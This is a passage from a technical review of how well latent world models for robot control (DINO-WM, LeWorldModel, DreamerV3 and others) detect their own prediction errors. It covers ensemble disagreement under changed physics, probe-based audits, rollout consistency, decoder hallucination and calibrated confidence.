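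| Floor turns slippery | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Contact friction switches from 0 to 2 | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Shove of 80 pixels, first step | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

Disagreement at the shove is 1.00 times its normal value by construction, because the displaced block appears in the frame that checks the prediction but not yet in the predictors' input. The informative measurement is two steps later, when the displaced block is well inside the input and disagreement was 0.74 times its normal value.

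Khan and Šiljak also tested disagreement as an alarm, with the threshold set so that 5% of unchanged rollouts would trigger it. The alarm went off in 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor and 3% after the shove, both below the false-alarm rate. An alarm based on surprise, with the same false-alarm rate, detected 85% of the 80-pixel shoves at the first step.

The lighting change raised disagreement to 1.13, more than any physical change did, even though it had no effect on the block. (The measured physical error rose to 1.04, which Khan and Šiljak attribute to the probe misreading the relit frames.) The friction switch raised disagreement to 1.07, which is only slightly lower, and the two were indistinguishable in a check with only 30 rollouts. But even if they are equal, disagreement doesn't distinguish a harmless change from one that raises the error by 45%.

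A warning about a change in appearance may still be useful to a planner. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of DINO-WM on Push-T with altered colours. It reached the goal in 94% of trials under the original conditions, 18% with a new block colour and 10% with a new background colour. Because DINO-WM plans towards a picture of the goal, a change in appearance can spoil the plan even if it hardly affects the prediction of the block's next position. Khan and Šiljak count a warning about the lighting change as a false alarm because they measure one-step error, but they did not test whether the change makes planning fail.

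Slowing the pusher's arm changed none of the three measures. The change may have been too mild, but surprise can also miss a real fault. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the total surprise mixes the effect of a fault with the model's existing error. Suppose the model predicts that a push will move the block 37 pixels, but it moves 40. If a worn motor then reduces the block's movement to 37 pixels, the surprise drops to zero. A weak arm also moves objects less, so there is less motion to mispredict.

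Li and colleagues address this by calculating how the prediction would change if something rotated or scaled the robot's commands, and keeping only the part of the surprise that such a change could produce. Across 254 simulated faults, their score detected faults about as well as their theory predicted, and in some cases far better than total surprise did. However, it is designed only for faults in how the robot carries out commands, not for changes such as a floor on which the block keeps sliding after the pusher has stopped.

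### Why did disagreement fall?

A signal unaffected by the physics should stay at 1, so the fall to 0.77 needs an explanation. Disagreement usually rises with the distance the block moves (rank correlation 0.57). On the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far per step, so disagreement should have risen. Khan and Šiljak sorted the steps into five groups by distance moved and compared the two floors within each group. Disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five, with ratios between 0.55 and 0.86.

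Contact between the pusher and the block is a possible explanation. On the ordinary floor, the block moves only while the pusher is touching it, and the result depends on exactly where they touch, so the predictors can disagree. On the slippery floor, the block can keep gliding after contact ends. Because both rollouts in a pair use the same actions, later pushes may also miss a block that has glided away. All three predictors would then make the same wrong prediction, that an untouched block stays still. Sorting by distance can't rule out this explanation, because a gliding block and a pushed block can cover the same distance.

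The same reasoning applies to a block that a shove has moved out of the pusher's path. If this reasoning is right, how far disagreement falls depends partly on the fixed actions, and it might fall less if the pusher followed the block. Disagreement would still not be a good alarm, because the predictors would agree with each other even when they made large errors on the slippery floor.

The distance moved did largely explain another of the study's results. When Khan and Šiljak compared whole rollouts at different fixed levels of friction, error seemed to rise slightly with friction, to 1.08, while disagreement fell to 0.82. The apparent rise in error came from the probe, which became less accurate at high friction. With the probe's bias removed, error also fell to 0.82. Most of the fall in disagreement disappeared when they compared only steps in which the block had moved equally far. They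 therefore don't count the whole-rollout comparison as evidence.

### Information that the encoder keeps and the predictor ignores

The disagreement could fail to detect a slippery floor because the frozen encoder discards the evidence or because the predictors don't use it. To find out which, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to tell changed rollouts from unchanged ones, using the same three encoded frames that the predictors receive. They report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random changed example higher than a random unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

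The classifier reached 1.00 for the lighting and 0.77 for the slippery floor, so the encoder had kept some evidence of the slippery floor. For the friction switch the classifier reached only 0.60, compared with 0.88 for a classifier that used the raw pixels. Encoding made the evidence of the switch much harder to find, so the encoder is at least part of the problem.

Khan and Šiljak acknowledge a weakness in these scores. The classifier could be detecting unusual block positions instead of the sliding itself, because a few steps after a change, the block is no longer where it would otherwise be. Testing this would require examples in which the block follows the same path under both kinds of physics.

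A second test doesn't depend on the classifier. Khan and Šiljak kept the current frame and the actions, but replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible movement from the input. This is a lot of information on the slippery floor, where the block travels a median of 46 pixels and turns 17 degrees across the three frames. For comparison, they also replaced the earlier frames with two from a different rollout. The figures below are for the slippery floor.

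| Earlier frames | Block error, released model | Block error, mean of the three predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 16.4 px | 16.8 px |
| Copies of the current frame | 16.1 px | 16.8 px |

Removing the movement made no measurable difference to the error. Using frames from a different rollout raised the latent error by 6% to 65%, depending on the model and the floor, and raised disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore use the content of earlier frames but make almost no use of how the block moved between them.

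The missing calculation is simple. A block that travels 46 pixels across three frames moves about 23 pixels between consecutive frames. Assuming that it keeps moving at that speed would probably give a better prediction on the slippery floor than the model's, which is wrong by 16 pixels. The extra frames don't help the released model under ordinary conditions either, where its latent error was 0.0588 with one real frame and 0.0605 with three.

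Khan and Šiljak trace the problem to the training data. On the ordinary floor, the block stops as soon as the pusher stops pushing it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Learning to measure the block's speed therefore does little to improve a model's predictions.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu et al., 2026) reports a similar effect from varying the training target. In the paper's simulator, a robot finger pushes objects that look alike but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. An object's speed barely changes the next frame but greatly changes the frame 16 steps later. For a model trained to predict only the next step, a linear probe recovered 30% of the variation in the object's velocity from the model's latent state. Training the same kind of model to predict 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised this to 64%.

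Longer prediction horizons might therefore lead DINO-WM to track the block's movement. But in the same study, making a quantity easier to recover did not ensure that the model used it correctly. One model's latent state revealed an object's drag almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

The failure on the slippery floor differs from the merged latent states in the theoretical argument. The encoder does give the predictors different inputs, but training has taught them all to treat those inputs alike, so a better predictor could fix the failure without a new encoder. Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would fix it, but they did not test one. Its members might disagree on the slippery floor if they had learned to use the earlier frames in different ways.

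### What the disagreement does measure

Under familiar conditions, disagreement predicts error fairly well one step ahead. Over 9,400 predictions, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 among predictions made at the same step, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. The block's movement explains only part of the correlation, which was still 0.41 with the distance moved held constant.

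This is why Khan and Šiljak describe disagreement as a measure of difficulty, not novelty. Fast movements and rotations are rarer in the training data and harder to predict, and the predictors both disagree more and make larger errors on them. A slippery floor is new in a different way, because an input that looks familiar now leads to an unfamiliar outcome.

Statisticians would call the lighting change a covariate shift, meaning a change in the inputs, and the slippery floor mainly a concept shift, meaning a change in what follows from a given input. Khan and Šiljak point out that the standard tests of uncertainty estimates under shift use corrupted images, or data from new cities and seasons. Ensembles do comparatively well on these tests, but the tests all change the inputs, so a good result is little evidence of how well an ensemble would handle a change in the physics.

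In imagined rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15. Each correlation was computed across rollouts at the same depth, a comparison that the average curves in the Berger study could not provide. Pooling all depths overstates the signal, because error and disagreement both grow during a rollout and so correlate even if disagreement can't distinguish accurate rollouts from inaccurate ones. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did.

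The predictors receive actions as input even in an imagined rollout, so their disagreement can respond to unfamiliar actions, but it did so only weakly. By step 10, the block error was 99 pixels for unfamiliar action sequences and 38 for familiar ones, while disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. By step 50, disagreement was lower for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones.

Vakalis found a similar limit for five predictors trained on frozen DINOv2 features. The rank correlation between their disagreement and the latent error was 0.678 for actions like those of the task, but 0.027 for random actions. Khan and Šiljak also measured physical error, in pixels, and found that disagreement between predictors ranked latent error far better than physical error. Testing disagreement only against latent error therefore overstates how well it predicts physical error.

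### How far the result reaches

The study covers one task and one world model, with a frozen encoder. V-JEPA 2 uses a different frozen encoder, and Dreamer trains its encoder along with the dynamics, so either could behave differently. The simulator is also deterministic, so the results don't show how disagreement behaves when the motor jitters or the camera is noisy.

The ensemble is a larger concern. It has only three members, each trained for about 5% of the released model's steps, and their latent error on held-out data was more than twice the released model's. Undertrained predictors disagree partly because they have not finished learning, and this could hide a weaker response to new physics. Khan and Šiljak reply that each result is a ratio, so a uniform excess of disagreement cancels out. An excess that varied from scene to scene would not cancel. They repeated the test with copied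 frames on the released model, which also ignored the block's movement, but they could not measure disagreement with only one copy of that model.

The probe's error is close in size to some of the effects it is used to measure. On real frames from the simulator, it misplaces the block by a median of 4.8 pixels, while the model's median error is 7.9 pixels. To check whether this mattered, Khan and Šiljak compared the probe's reading of each prediction with its reading of the real next frame, so that any bias common to both would cancel. With this correction, the error ratio rose from 2.79 to 3.04 for the slippery floor and from 11.2 to 13.9 for the shove, and fell from 1.45 to 1.35 for the friction switch. The probe therefore didn't create the main result. But the correction also cancels any mistake the encoder makes in both readings, so it can't replace a comparison with the simulator's true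 positions.

Khan and Šiljak also describe disagreement as the only uncertainty estimate that can be added to such a model before the next frame arrives. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*. They train a separate network on DINO-WM's rollouts to turn each prediction into a heatmap of where points on an object will end up. A wide or two-peaked heatmap means that similar predictions have led to different outcomes.

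In a block-lifting task, the heatmaps' probabilities matched the actual success rate across 5,117 attempts. Planning with them lifted the block in 86.3% of trials, compared with 59.8% for a method that used a single predicted location. Because the heatmap network's training target is the real outcome, it can learn to account for errors that an ensemble's members would share. But it was trained on rollouts under one set of physics, and its inputs are the predictor's internal signals. If the predictor doesn't account for sliding, nothing obvious would make the heatmap widen on a slippery floor. Yin and colleagues did not test such a change.

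### Predictors that infer the physics from recent history

Khan and Šiljak propose predictors that infer the current physics from how objects have just responded to the robot's actions. They base this on a method for legged robots that estimates friction, load and terrain from about half a second of movement. Several groups published tests of this idea in October and November 2026 and found that it can improve predictions, but none tested whether it makes ensemble disagreement a better warning.

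The closest test, *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), uses the same world model and task. It gives the T-shaped block a hidden centre of mass, which changes how the block turns when pushed. Before planning, the robot records a short clip of itself pushing the block. A second network compresses the clip into one vector, which the predictor receives as an extra input. The study trained all versions of the model on 135 centres of mass and tested them on 15 new ones.

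DINO-WM reached the goal in 53.3% of 75 trials. A version with a longer history of frames reached it in 54.7%, and the version with the clip in 62.7%. The clip added only seven successes over DINO-WM, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that it helps, but the rollouts also became more accurate. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the pusher and block was 51.5% for DINO-WM, 55.9% with the longer history and 65.1% with the clip. More frames alone did not help much, even with varied training data.

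That is one reason to doubt Khan and Šiljak's expectation that training on several levels of friction would fix the case they studied. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026) give another in *LeMémoire*. They trained LeWorldModel on Push-T under many kinds of physics. The model had no way to infer which kind applied, so it learned to predict an average over them. Under physics outside the training range, it succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the original model, which had trained on only one kind. Adding a memory of the robot's own past actions and their outcomes raised the success rate to 72.3%.

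Most of the gain needed experience from earlier episodes. A version limited to the current episode reached 58.8%. When the physics changed every 25 episodes, the memory took about ten episodes to adjust, which is far too slow to detect that a robot's floor has just become slippery. Friction was also the hardest property to recover from the memory's summary. A linear probe explained 84% of the variation in damping but could not recover friction, although the summary shifted steadily as friction increased.

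Information about the physics helps only if the predictor can use it. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) had a simulated pusher make three test pushes before each prediction in V-JEPA 2's frozen feature space. Using the results reduced prediction error by 11.6% to 12.8%. A simpler design reduced it by only 6.9% to 7.8%, even when given the object's true physical properties. Adding a component that translates the object's expected position and angle into visual features roughly tripled the benefit of knowing those properties.

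Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that varying the physics during training may not really test such methods. Different physical settings can produce nearly the same movements in the situations a robot visits, or the current state may already reveal the setting. In either case, there is little to infer from history. Testing Khan and Šiljak's proposal would therefore require situations like the sliding block, in which the current frame isn't enough.

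Another approach keeps training the predictor while the robot works. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates it after each real outcome, and *JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports better planning under all eight of the physical changes it tested. Results vary with the setting, since *AdaJEPA*'s method reached only 48.8% in the Push-T comparison by Pinon and colleagues. Both methods use prediction errors after a step has gone wrong, and they aim to correct the model rather than estimate how far to trust it.

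Disagreement between predictors may become useful if the model infers the physics, but no published study appears to have tested this by training several such predictors, making the floor slippery and checking whether their spread rises with the error. A result from Pinon and colleagues suggests a related signal. Their model summarised the same physics several times, each time from a different set of five episodes. Planning succeeded less often when these summaries disagreed more, with a rank correlation of −0.63 across 32 kinds of physics. This disagreement comes from varying the episodes given to one model, rather than from comparing several networks on the same input.

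## Audits that separate encoder errors from dynamics errors

Khan and Šiljak tested whether their encoder had lost the evidence of a slippery floor or their predictors had failed to use it. Vakalis developed this kind of check into a general procedure for any quantity that a simulator can report. The results show that a world model can encode a quantity correctly and still mispredict how actions change it, even when its overall latent error looks acceptable.

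### Three gates

The main test uses the running cheetah from the DeepMind Control Suite. The quantity is the speed of the torso, and the world model is LeWorldModel, which learned from images of the cheetah without rewards. The audit has three steps, which Vakalis calls gates:

1. Fit a linear probe that reads the current speed from the encodings of real frames, and check it on other real frames.
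2. Run several short action sequences in the simulator from the same starting state and encode the real outcomes. From these encodings, the probe must be able to detect how the actions changed the speed.
3. Run the same sequences through the world model without new images. Apply the probe to the imagined outcomes and compare the predicted effects with the real ones.

The comparison in step 3 counts only if the model has passed the first two gates. Otherwise, a wrong effect could come from the encoder or the probe, so Vakalis reports the result as uncertified instead of attributing the error to the dynamics. Vakalis fixed the probe and the pass marks using 48 groups of scenarios before scoring each model on 96 other groups.

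The order of the gates follows from how encoder and dynamics errors add up over a rollout. Suppose errors grow by 10% per step over five steps. An encoder error of 0.2 at the start then contributes at most 0.32 to the final error, and a dynamics error of 0.05 at every step contributes at most 0.31, so a total of 0.63 would not show which network to fix.

### Right direction in feature space, wrong effect on speed

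The table gives R-squared values, where 1 means a perfect prediction. For the effects of actions, a value below zero means the model did worse than predicting no effect.

| Task and model | Current value, real frames | Action effect, real outcomes | Action effect, imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 checkpoints) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
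| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29, 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's latent state contains the current speed, and the probe detects some of the real effect of the actions. But the model's own predictions five steps ahead are far worse than predictions that assume the actions have no effect.

The dynamics network still responds to the actions, but it predicts their effect on speed poorly. Vakalis compared the predicted change in all features with the real change, and the two pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that the probe decodes as speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect on speed, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

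An invented example with two features, the cheetah's posture and its speed, shows how this can happen. An action changes them by (10, 2), but the model predicts (10, −3). The cosine similarity is 0.88, even though the model predicts that the cheetah slows down when it actually speeds up.

Any score based on feature distance can hide a bad prediction of a small but important feature, because it sums over all features and the large ones may be predicted accurately. This applies to latent error, surprise and the distance to the goal that DINO-WM uses for planning. Latent disagreement has a similar problem, because the predictors' disagreement about speed, for example, may be a tiny share of their total spread.

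A check for plausibility can miss the same kind of error. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to measure how far a predicted latent state lies from the states that could follow the current one. On two simulated navigation tasks, it detected bad DINO-WM predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.80. But the network doesn't receive the action, so it can't detect when a predicted state is possible but would have followed from a different action. The team also found that part of the prediction error runs along the set of valid latent states, so a wrong prediction can still look plausible.

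The Cheetah result is weak at the second gate because, even from real outcomes, the probe explains only 13% to 20% of the variation in the actions' effects, so it measures small changes in speed poorly. The probe was also trained only on real frames, so it may turn small oddities in imagined latent states into large errors. Vakalis describes the pattern but does not settle on a cause or test whether a planner using the model would choose worse actions.

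### How general the failure is

Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged body, is a cleaner test because the probe explains 73% to 79% of the variation in the real effects. One of the three LeWorldModel runs still did worse than predicting no effect, while the other two predicted part of the real effect. The runs differ only in their random seed, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how severe the failure is.

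PreJEPA, the family of predictors on frozen DINOv2 features in which Vakalis measured disagreement, has milder errors. Its predicted effects shrink towards zero instead of pointing the wrong way. In every run of both families, the imagined outcome was still reliably less accurate than the probe's reading of the real outcome, though only a nearly perfect prediction could match that reading.

Vakalis audited LeWorldModel and PreJEPA, which both take images as input, and also TD-MPC2. Much of the TD-MPC2 evidence does not concern vision, because the released multi-task models receive measured body states. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) confirm this for the largest of these models.

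Vakalis also compares models on a coarser score, which measures error in the whole decoded outcome rather than in the effect of the action. On that score, LeWorldModel's error on Cheetah was less than half of TD-MPC2's (0.38 against 0.84), although only LeWorldModel had to work from images. Yet the same kind of model failed badly on action effects. Both results can hold if the cheetah's state after five steps depends mainly on its starting state, because a model can then predict the outcome fairly well and still misjudge the action's effect.

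The audit is often inconclusive. Vakalis applied it to three TD-MPC2 runs across 24 combinations of model size, action type and action size, and every combination failed at the first or second gate.

### Disagreement near the training data and away from it

In the PreJEPA family, disagreement tracked feature error for task-like actions but not for random actions. Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the actions separately. The rank correlation between disagreement and error weakened as either one moved away from the training data, so disagreement is also less informative when the actions are familiar but the starting situation is not.

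PreJEPA's shrunken effects may explain part of this. Its imagined outcomes for different actions were closer together than the real outcomes, and they were shifted towards the training data. If all five predictors underestimate the effect of an unusual action, that shared error adds nothing to their spread. Vakalis did not test this explanation.

An obvious remedy is to add a warning for distance from the training data. Vakalis averaged the percentile of the disagreement with a score for that distance, giving each equal weight. Within PreJEPA, this raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, unchanged, to new runs of two other families:

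| Model family | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The losses are small but reliable, and for LeWorldModel they appeared in every run. Vakalis recommends using disagreement alone by default and adding a distance correction only after testing it on the model family in question. The table also gives disagreement some support, since it ranked errors in both families without any adjustment. TD-MPC2's lead may come partly from its input, because it receives body states and so can't make errors in encoding images. All of these tests use one task, and a rank correlation doesn't provide a threshold above which a prediction is unsafe.

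### What a DreamerV3 sample leaves out

In DreamerV3, the encoder outputs probabilities for a set of discrete codes, and the model draws a sample from them. Vakalis applied the first gate to six parts of the latent state in four DreamerV3 checkpoints to find out which carry the current value of the quantity. The posterior's logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities, passed in all four checkpoints, and the probabilities passed in two. The sample, the most likely codes, the recurrent memory, and the memory joined to the sample never passed. In a separate test, even 1,024 samples did not recover the quantity in every run.

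Logits preserve differences between very small probabilities. A code with a probability of 0.001 has a clearly higher logit than one with a probability of 0.00001, but neither is likely to appear in a sample. If part of the information lies in such differences, sampling removes it. Imagined rollouts start from a sample, and disagreement heads may also take the sampled state as input, so information can be present in the encoder's logits without reaching the dynamics model or those heads.

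The result depends on the probe, since a more flexible one might recover the quantity from the sample. On a simpler task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider joined DreamerV3's memory to its posterior probabilities and trained a small neural network as the probe. The probe predicted velocities with about 10% of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels. Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's rollouts, so his finding concerns only the model's representation of the present.

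### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting the next latent state must give the same result as encoding the next real observation, and two different physical states must never share a latent state. They measure the prediction condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC):

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=R^2\big(z_H,\hat z_H\big)$$

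Here $\hat z_H$ is the latent state the model predicts after $H$ steps without new observations, and $z_H$ is the one the encoder infers from the real observations. The researchers compute R-squared across 1,000 episodes. It is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always predicting the average latent state. A collapsed encoder would make prediction easy, so they also fit probes to check that positions and velocities are still present in the latent state.

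DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel were trained on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and reaching with a two-link arm. Each model was trained once on images and once on the true physical state. The table gives LRC after ten steps on CartPole.

| Model | From physical states | From images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
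| LeWorldModel | 100% | 97% |

Reward did not track LRC. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images despite their poor rollouts. LeWorldModel had the best rollouts from images but scored only 151 on CartPole, compared with 757 when it received physical states.

To find out how TD-MPC2 did this, the researchers removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone, using a probe to score the predicted states. With a long enough planning horizon, the versions trained on physical states again reached about 900 points out of 1,000 on the two swing-up tasks, while those trained on images reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. The removed networks had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics, so a good task score did not show that the dynamics were accurate.

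Vakalis found a closer link between accuracy and reward in the released TD-MPC2 models. Across five model sizes on Cheetah, return fell as the error in decoded outcomes grew (rank correlation −0.90), while the error in predicted rewards stayed small. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found no link across 30 tasks in the largest of these models (−0.11). The results are compatible because Vakalis compared models on one task, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared easy and hard tasks within one model.

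Further experiments on CartPole traced part of the problem to the encoder. From images, the models encoded positions well but velocities poorly. Supplying the true velocities to the encoder raised TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps from 30% to 81%. The same change did not help DreamerV3, and LeWorldModel's reward remained far below the level it reached with physical states.

The researchers also replaced the images with a reversibly scrambled version of the physical state, which preserves all the original information. LeWorldModel solved the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two. A latent state can therefore contain nearly all the information about the physical state and still be in coordinates that make the dynamics hard to learn. This kind of failure comes from the encoder and the dynamics together, and the audit's first gate would not detect it.

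LRC alone cannot separate encoder errors from dynamics errors either. In one test, the researchers planned with the true CartPole simulator instead of a learned model and added noise to either the dynamics or the encoder. Noise in the dynamics lowered both LRC and reward, while a probe still read the state perfectly. When the dynamics were exact but the encoder was noisy, LRC collapsed, although probe accuracy stayed high and reward could too.

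LRC also rewards a model for predicting what would happen regardless of the action. Because the episodes start in different states, a model can score well by carrying those differences forward, even if it predicts the actions' effects incorrectly. Vakalis's third gate avoids this by comparing different actions from the same starting state.

### What probes and image decoders can hide or invent

Both audits depend on probes, which introduce their own errors. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked LRC against a version that decodes the predictions into physical quantities, and the two agreed well (rank correlation 0.81). But they warn that imagined latent states can drift from the real encodings the probes were trained on, so some of the apparent physical error may come from the probe. For the same reason, *Where World Models Break* (2026) attributes LeWorldModel's failures to the model and the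 probe together.

An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee that a planner can use the information the probe recovers. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T. Their probe scores differ by less than 0.03 in R-squared, but their success rates range from 49.3% to 92.7%. A planner that compares latent states by distance needs those distances to reflect progress towards the goal, and a probe doesn't test that.

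A poor image decoder can make a good world model look bad. *LePlanner* (2026) shows what a planner imagined in two environments, using a separate decoder for each. The decoder for a two-room navigation task reconstructs new frames almost perfectly, but the Push-T decoder is only 3.7 times better than always drawing the average frame. The paper therefore warns against treating blur in its pictures as evidence about the world model.

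Decoded pictures can also make a bad prediction look good. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), predicted latent states decode into recognisable scenes even though the robot's control fails. The decoder had also trained on predicted latent states, which can teach a decoder to draw the correct scene from a slightly wrong latent state. The paper reasonably uses the pictures only to argue that the latent states retain some visual information.

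Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks. When the model encoded and reconstructed an unseen maze, it sometimes put the agent and goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. The dynamics then predicted movement through the wrong maze. Across ten unseen tasks, reconstructed frames had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 17 decibels, compared with 38 on familiar tasks, which means roughly a hundred times the squared error per pixel.

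Hansen and Wang also retrained parts of the model on new data from those tasks, which helps locate the fault. After they retrained only the dynamics on data from random actions, the predicted video was still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When they retrained the encoder and decoder as well, it was 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame. Because they retrained the encoder and decoder together, the experiment doesn't show which one produced the false walls.

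They propose a warning signal that uses the decoder. The software decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original latent state:

$$u_r=\big\|\hat z-\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat z))\big\|$$

Hansen and Wang divided the signal by the typical amount of motion in each task and used the result to detect rollouts that were no better than repeating the last frame. Its AUROC was 0.919, slightly below the 0.927 for the amount of motion alone. The signal was more useful for detecting tasks on which the model ignored the actions, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.803 for motion. In principle, the round trip could leave a maze with familiar walls unchanged, in which case the signal would stay low. On average, though, the signal on the unseen tasks was almost four times as high before retraining as after.

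### Calibrated confidence for decoded video

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes uncertainty estimation for video generators as largely underexplored. It notes that an earlier method, from *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025), gives a single confidence value for a whole task. A viewer can't use that value to tell which parts of a decoded video to trust.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, estimate confidence for every small part of every frame. Their method, C3, adds a network that reads the video model's internal features. For each element $\hat x$ of the predicted latent video, it estimates the probability

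$$P\big(|\hat x-x^*|\le\varepsilon\big)$$

where $x^*$ is the matching element of the encoded real video and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. One version of C3 lets the user change the tolerance after training.

The network learns with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. An example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the element is accurate and 0 if not). If an element is accurate 70% of the time, predicting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while predicting 1 gives 0.3.

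The software displays the result by mixing the encodings of solid red, green and blue frames according to the confidence values and decoding the mixture into a heatmap. In one example, the video model generates a nonexistent carrot in the robot's gripper, and the heatmap marks that area as uncertain.

C3's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match how often the elements are accurate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07 on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and 0.10 on 50 new recordings of a real arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper decorations. Mei and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. The gripper decorations did not noticeably change how the arm moved, and none of the five conditions deliberately changed the physics, so the test doesn't show how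 C3 would respond to a change such as a slippery floor.

Confidence values can be well calibrated without separating accurate parts from inaccurate ones. A forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 70% of days, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The correlation between C3's confidence and the latent error was −0.37 for the version with a fixed tolerance, −0.17 for the adjustable one and −0.15 on DROID, where −1 would be ideal. In a separate comparison, C3 reached −0.36, while the spread among several videos generated by the same model reached a slightly stronger 0.42 but required generating every video several times.

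C3 also measures accuracy against the encoding of the real video. If the encoder omits a small object, a prediction without that object can count as accurate. The network never compares the decoded picture with the real one, so the heatmap doesn't cover the decoder's own mistakes. In the team's tests, latent error correlates with standard measures of image quality, so the encoder preserves much of the visible scene. But a small object contributes little to those measures, even if it matters to the task.

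Calibration also depends on how the robot acts. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) applied conformal prediction to a version of DINO-WM, using 192 one-step transitions from a real robot arm. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a threshold that a chosen share of the errors on similar data, here 90%, should fall below. The researchers calibrated the threshold on a sample weighted towards small movements and tested it on one weighted towards large movements, which the model predicts less accurately. Only 55.0% of the test errors fell below it.

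Giving more weight to the calibration data that resembled the new movements restored the share to 90.9%. The size of a movement is known before its outcome, so this correction requires no recordings of new outcomes. But it assumes that the same situation and action still lead to the same distribution of outcomes, which would not hold if the floor became slippery. The threshold also applies to total feature error, so a prediction's error could fall below it even if the prediction were as wrong about one important quantity as LeWorldModel was about the cheetah's speed.

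## Images that mislead the encoder or leave out what matters

Latent error, surprise and C3's confidence values all compare a prediction with the encoding of a real image, using that encoding as ground truth. The encoding can be wrong if the image is unlike those the encoder was trained on. It can also lack information needed to recognize that an action is dangerous, either because the camera didn't capture it or because the encoder discarded it.

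### How an unfamiliar image can look familiar

Training an encoder makes it keep distinctions that help on the training images, but barely constrains how it responds to features that never varied in those images.

Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, the block's position $x_1$ and the redness of the table $x_2$. In training, $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 10 and $x_2$ is always 0. Three encoders then fit the data equally well. The robot moves to a redder table, where $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$:

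| Encoder | Latent state on the red table | Familiar? | Block's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | yes | right |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 7 | yes | wrong by 3 |
| $(x_1,x_2)$ | (4, 3) | no | right |

In research on image classifiers, feature collapse means that an encoder places unfamiliar inputs among the features of familiar ones. (This differs from the collapse that LeWorldModel guards against, in which every frame gets the same vector.) The first two encoders both do this. It is harmless in the first, but harmful in the second because the dynamics heads receive a 7 that looks like any other 7, so nothing in their input would make their predictions disagree. The third encoder triggers an alarm over a harmless change. Surprise might detect the moment the table changes, but not the constant shift that follows.

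### New textures, weather and backgrounds

*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) tests DreamerV3 with different encoders after changes to the scene. In one task, a simulated arm with a camera on its wrist picks up household objects. New objects in new positions lowered the return by only 4.7% on average across all the encoders. A darker wood texture on the table lowered it by 106% for DreamerV3's usual encoder, which learns from scratch, so the agent did worse than one acting at random. It tended to turn the camera away from the table. The drop was 28% with a DINOv2 encoder in which only the last quarter of the layers were fine-tuned.

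The second task was highway driving in CARLA. The agent with the usual encoder lost 79% of its return in clouds, fog and rain, and 87% in fog at night. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%. Each figure is based on three training runs.

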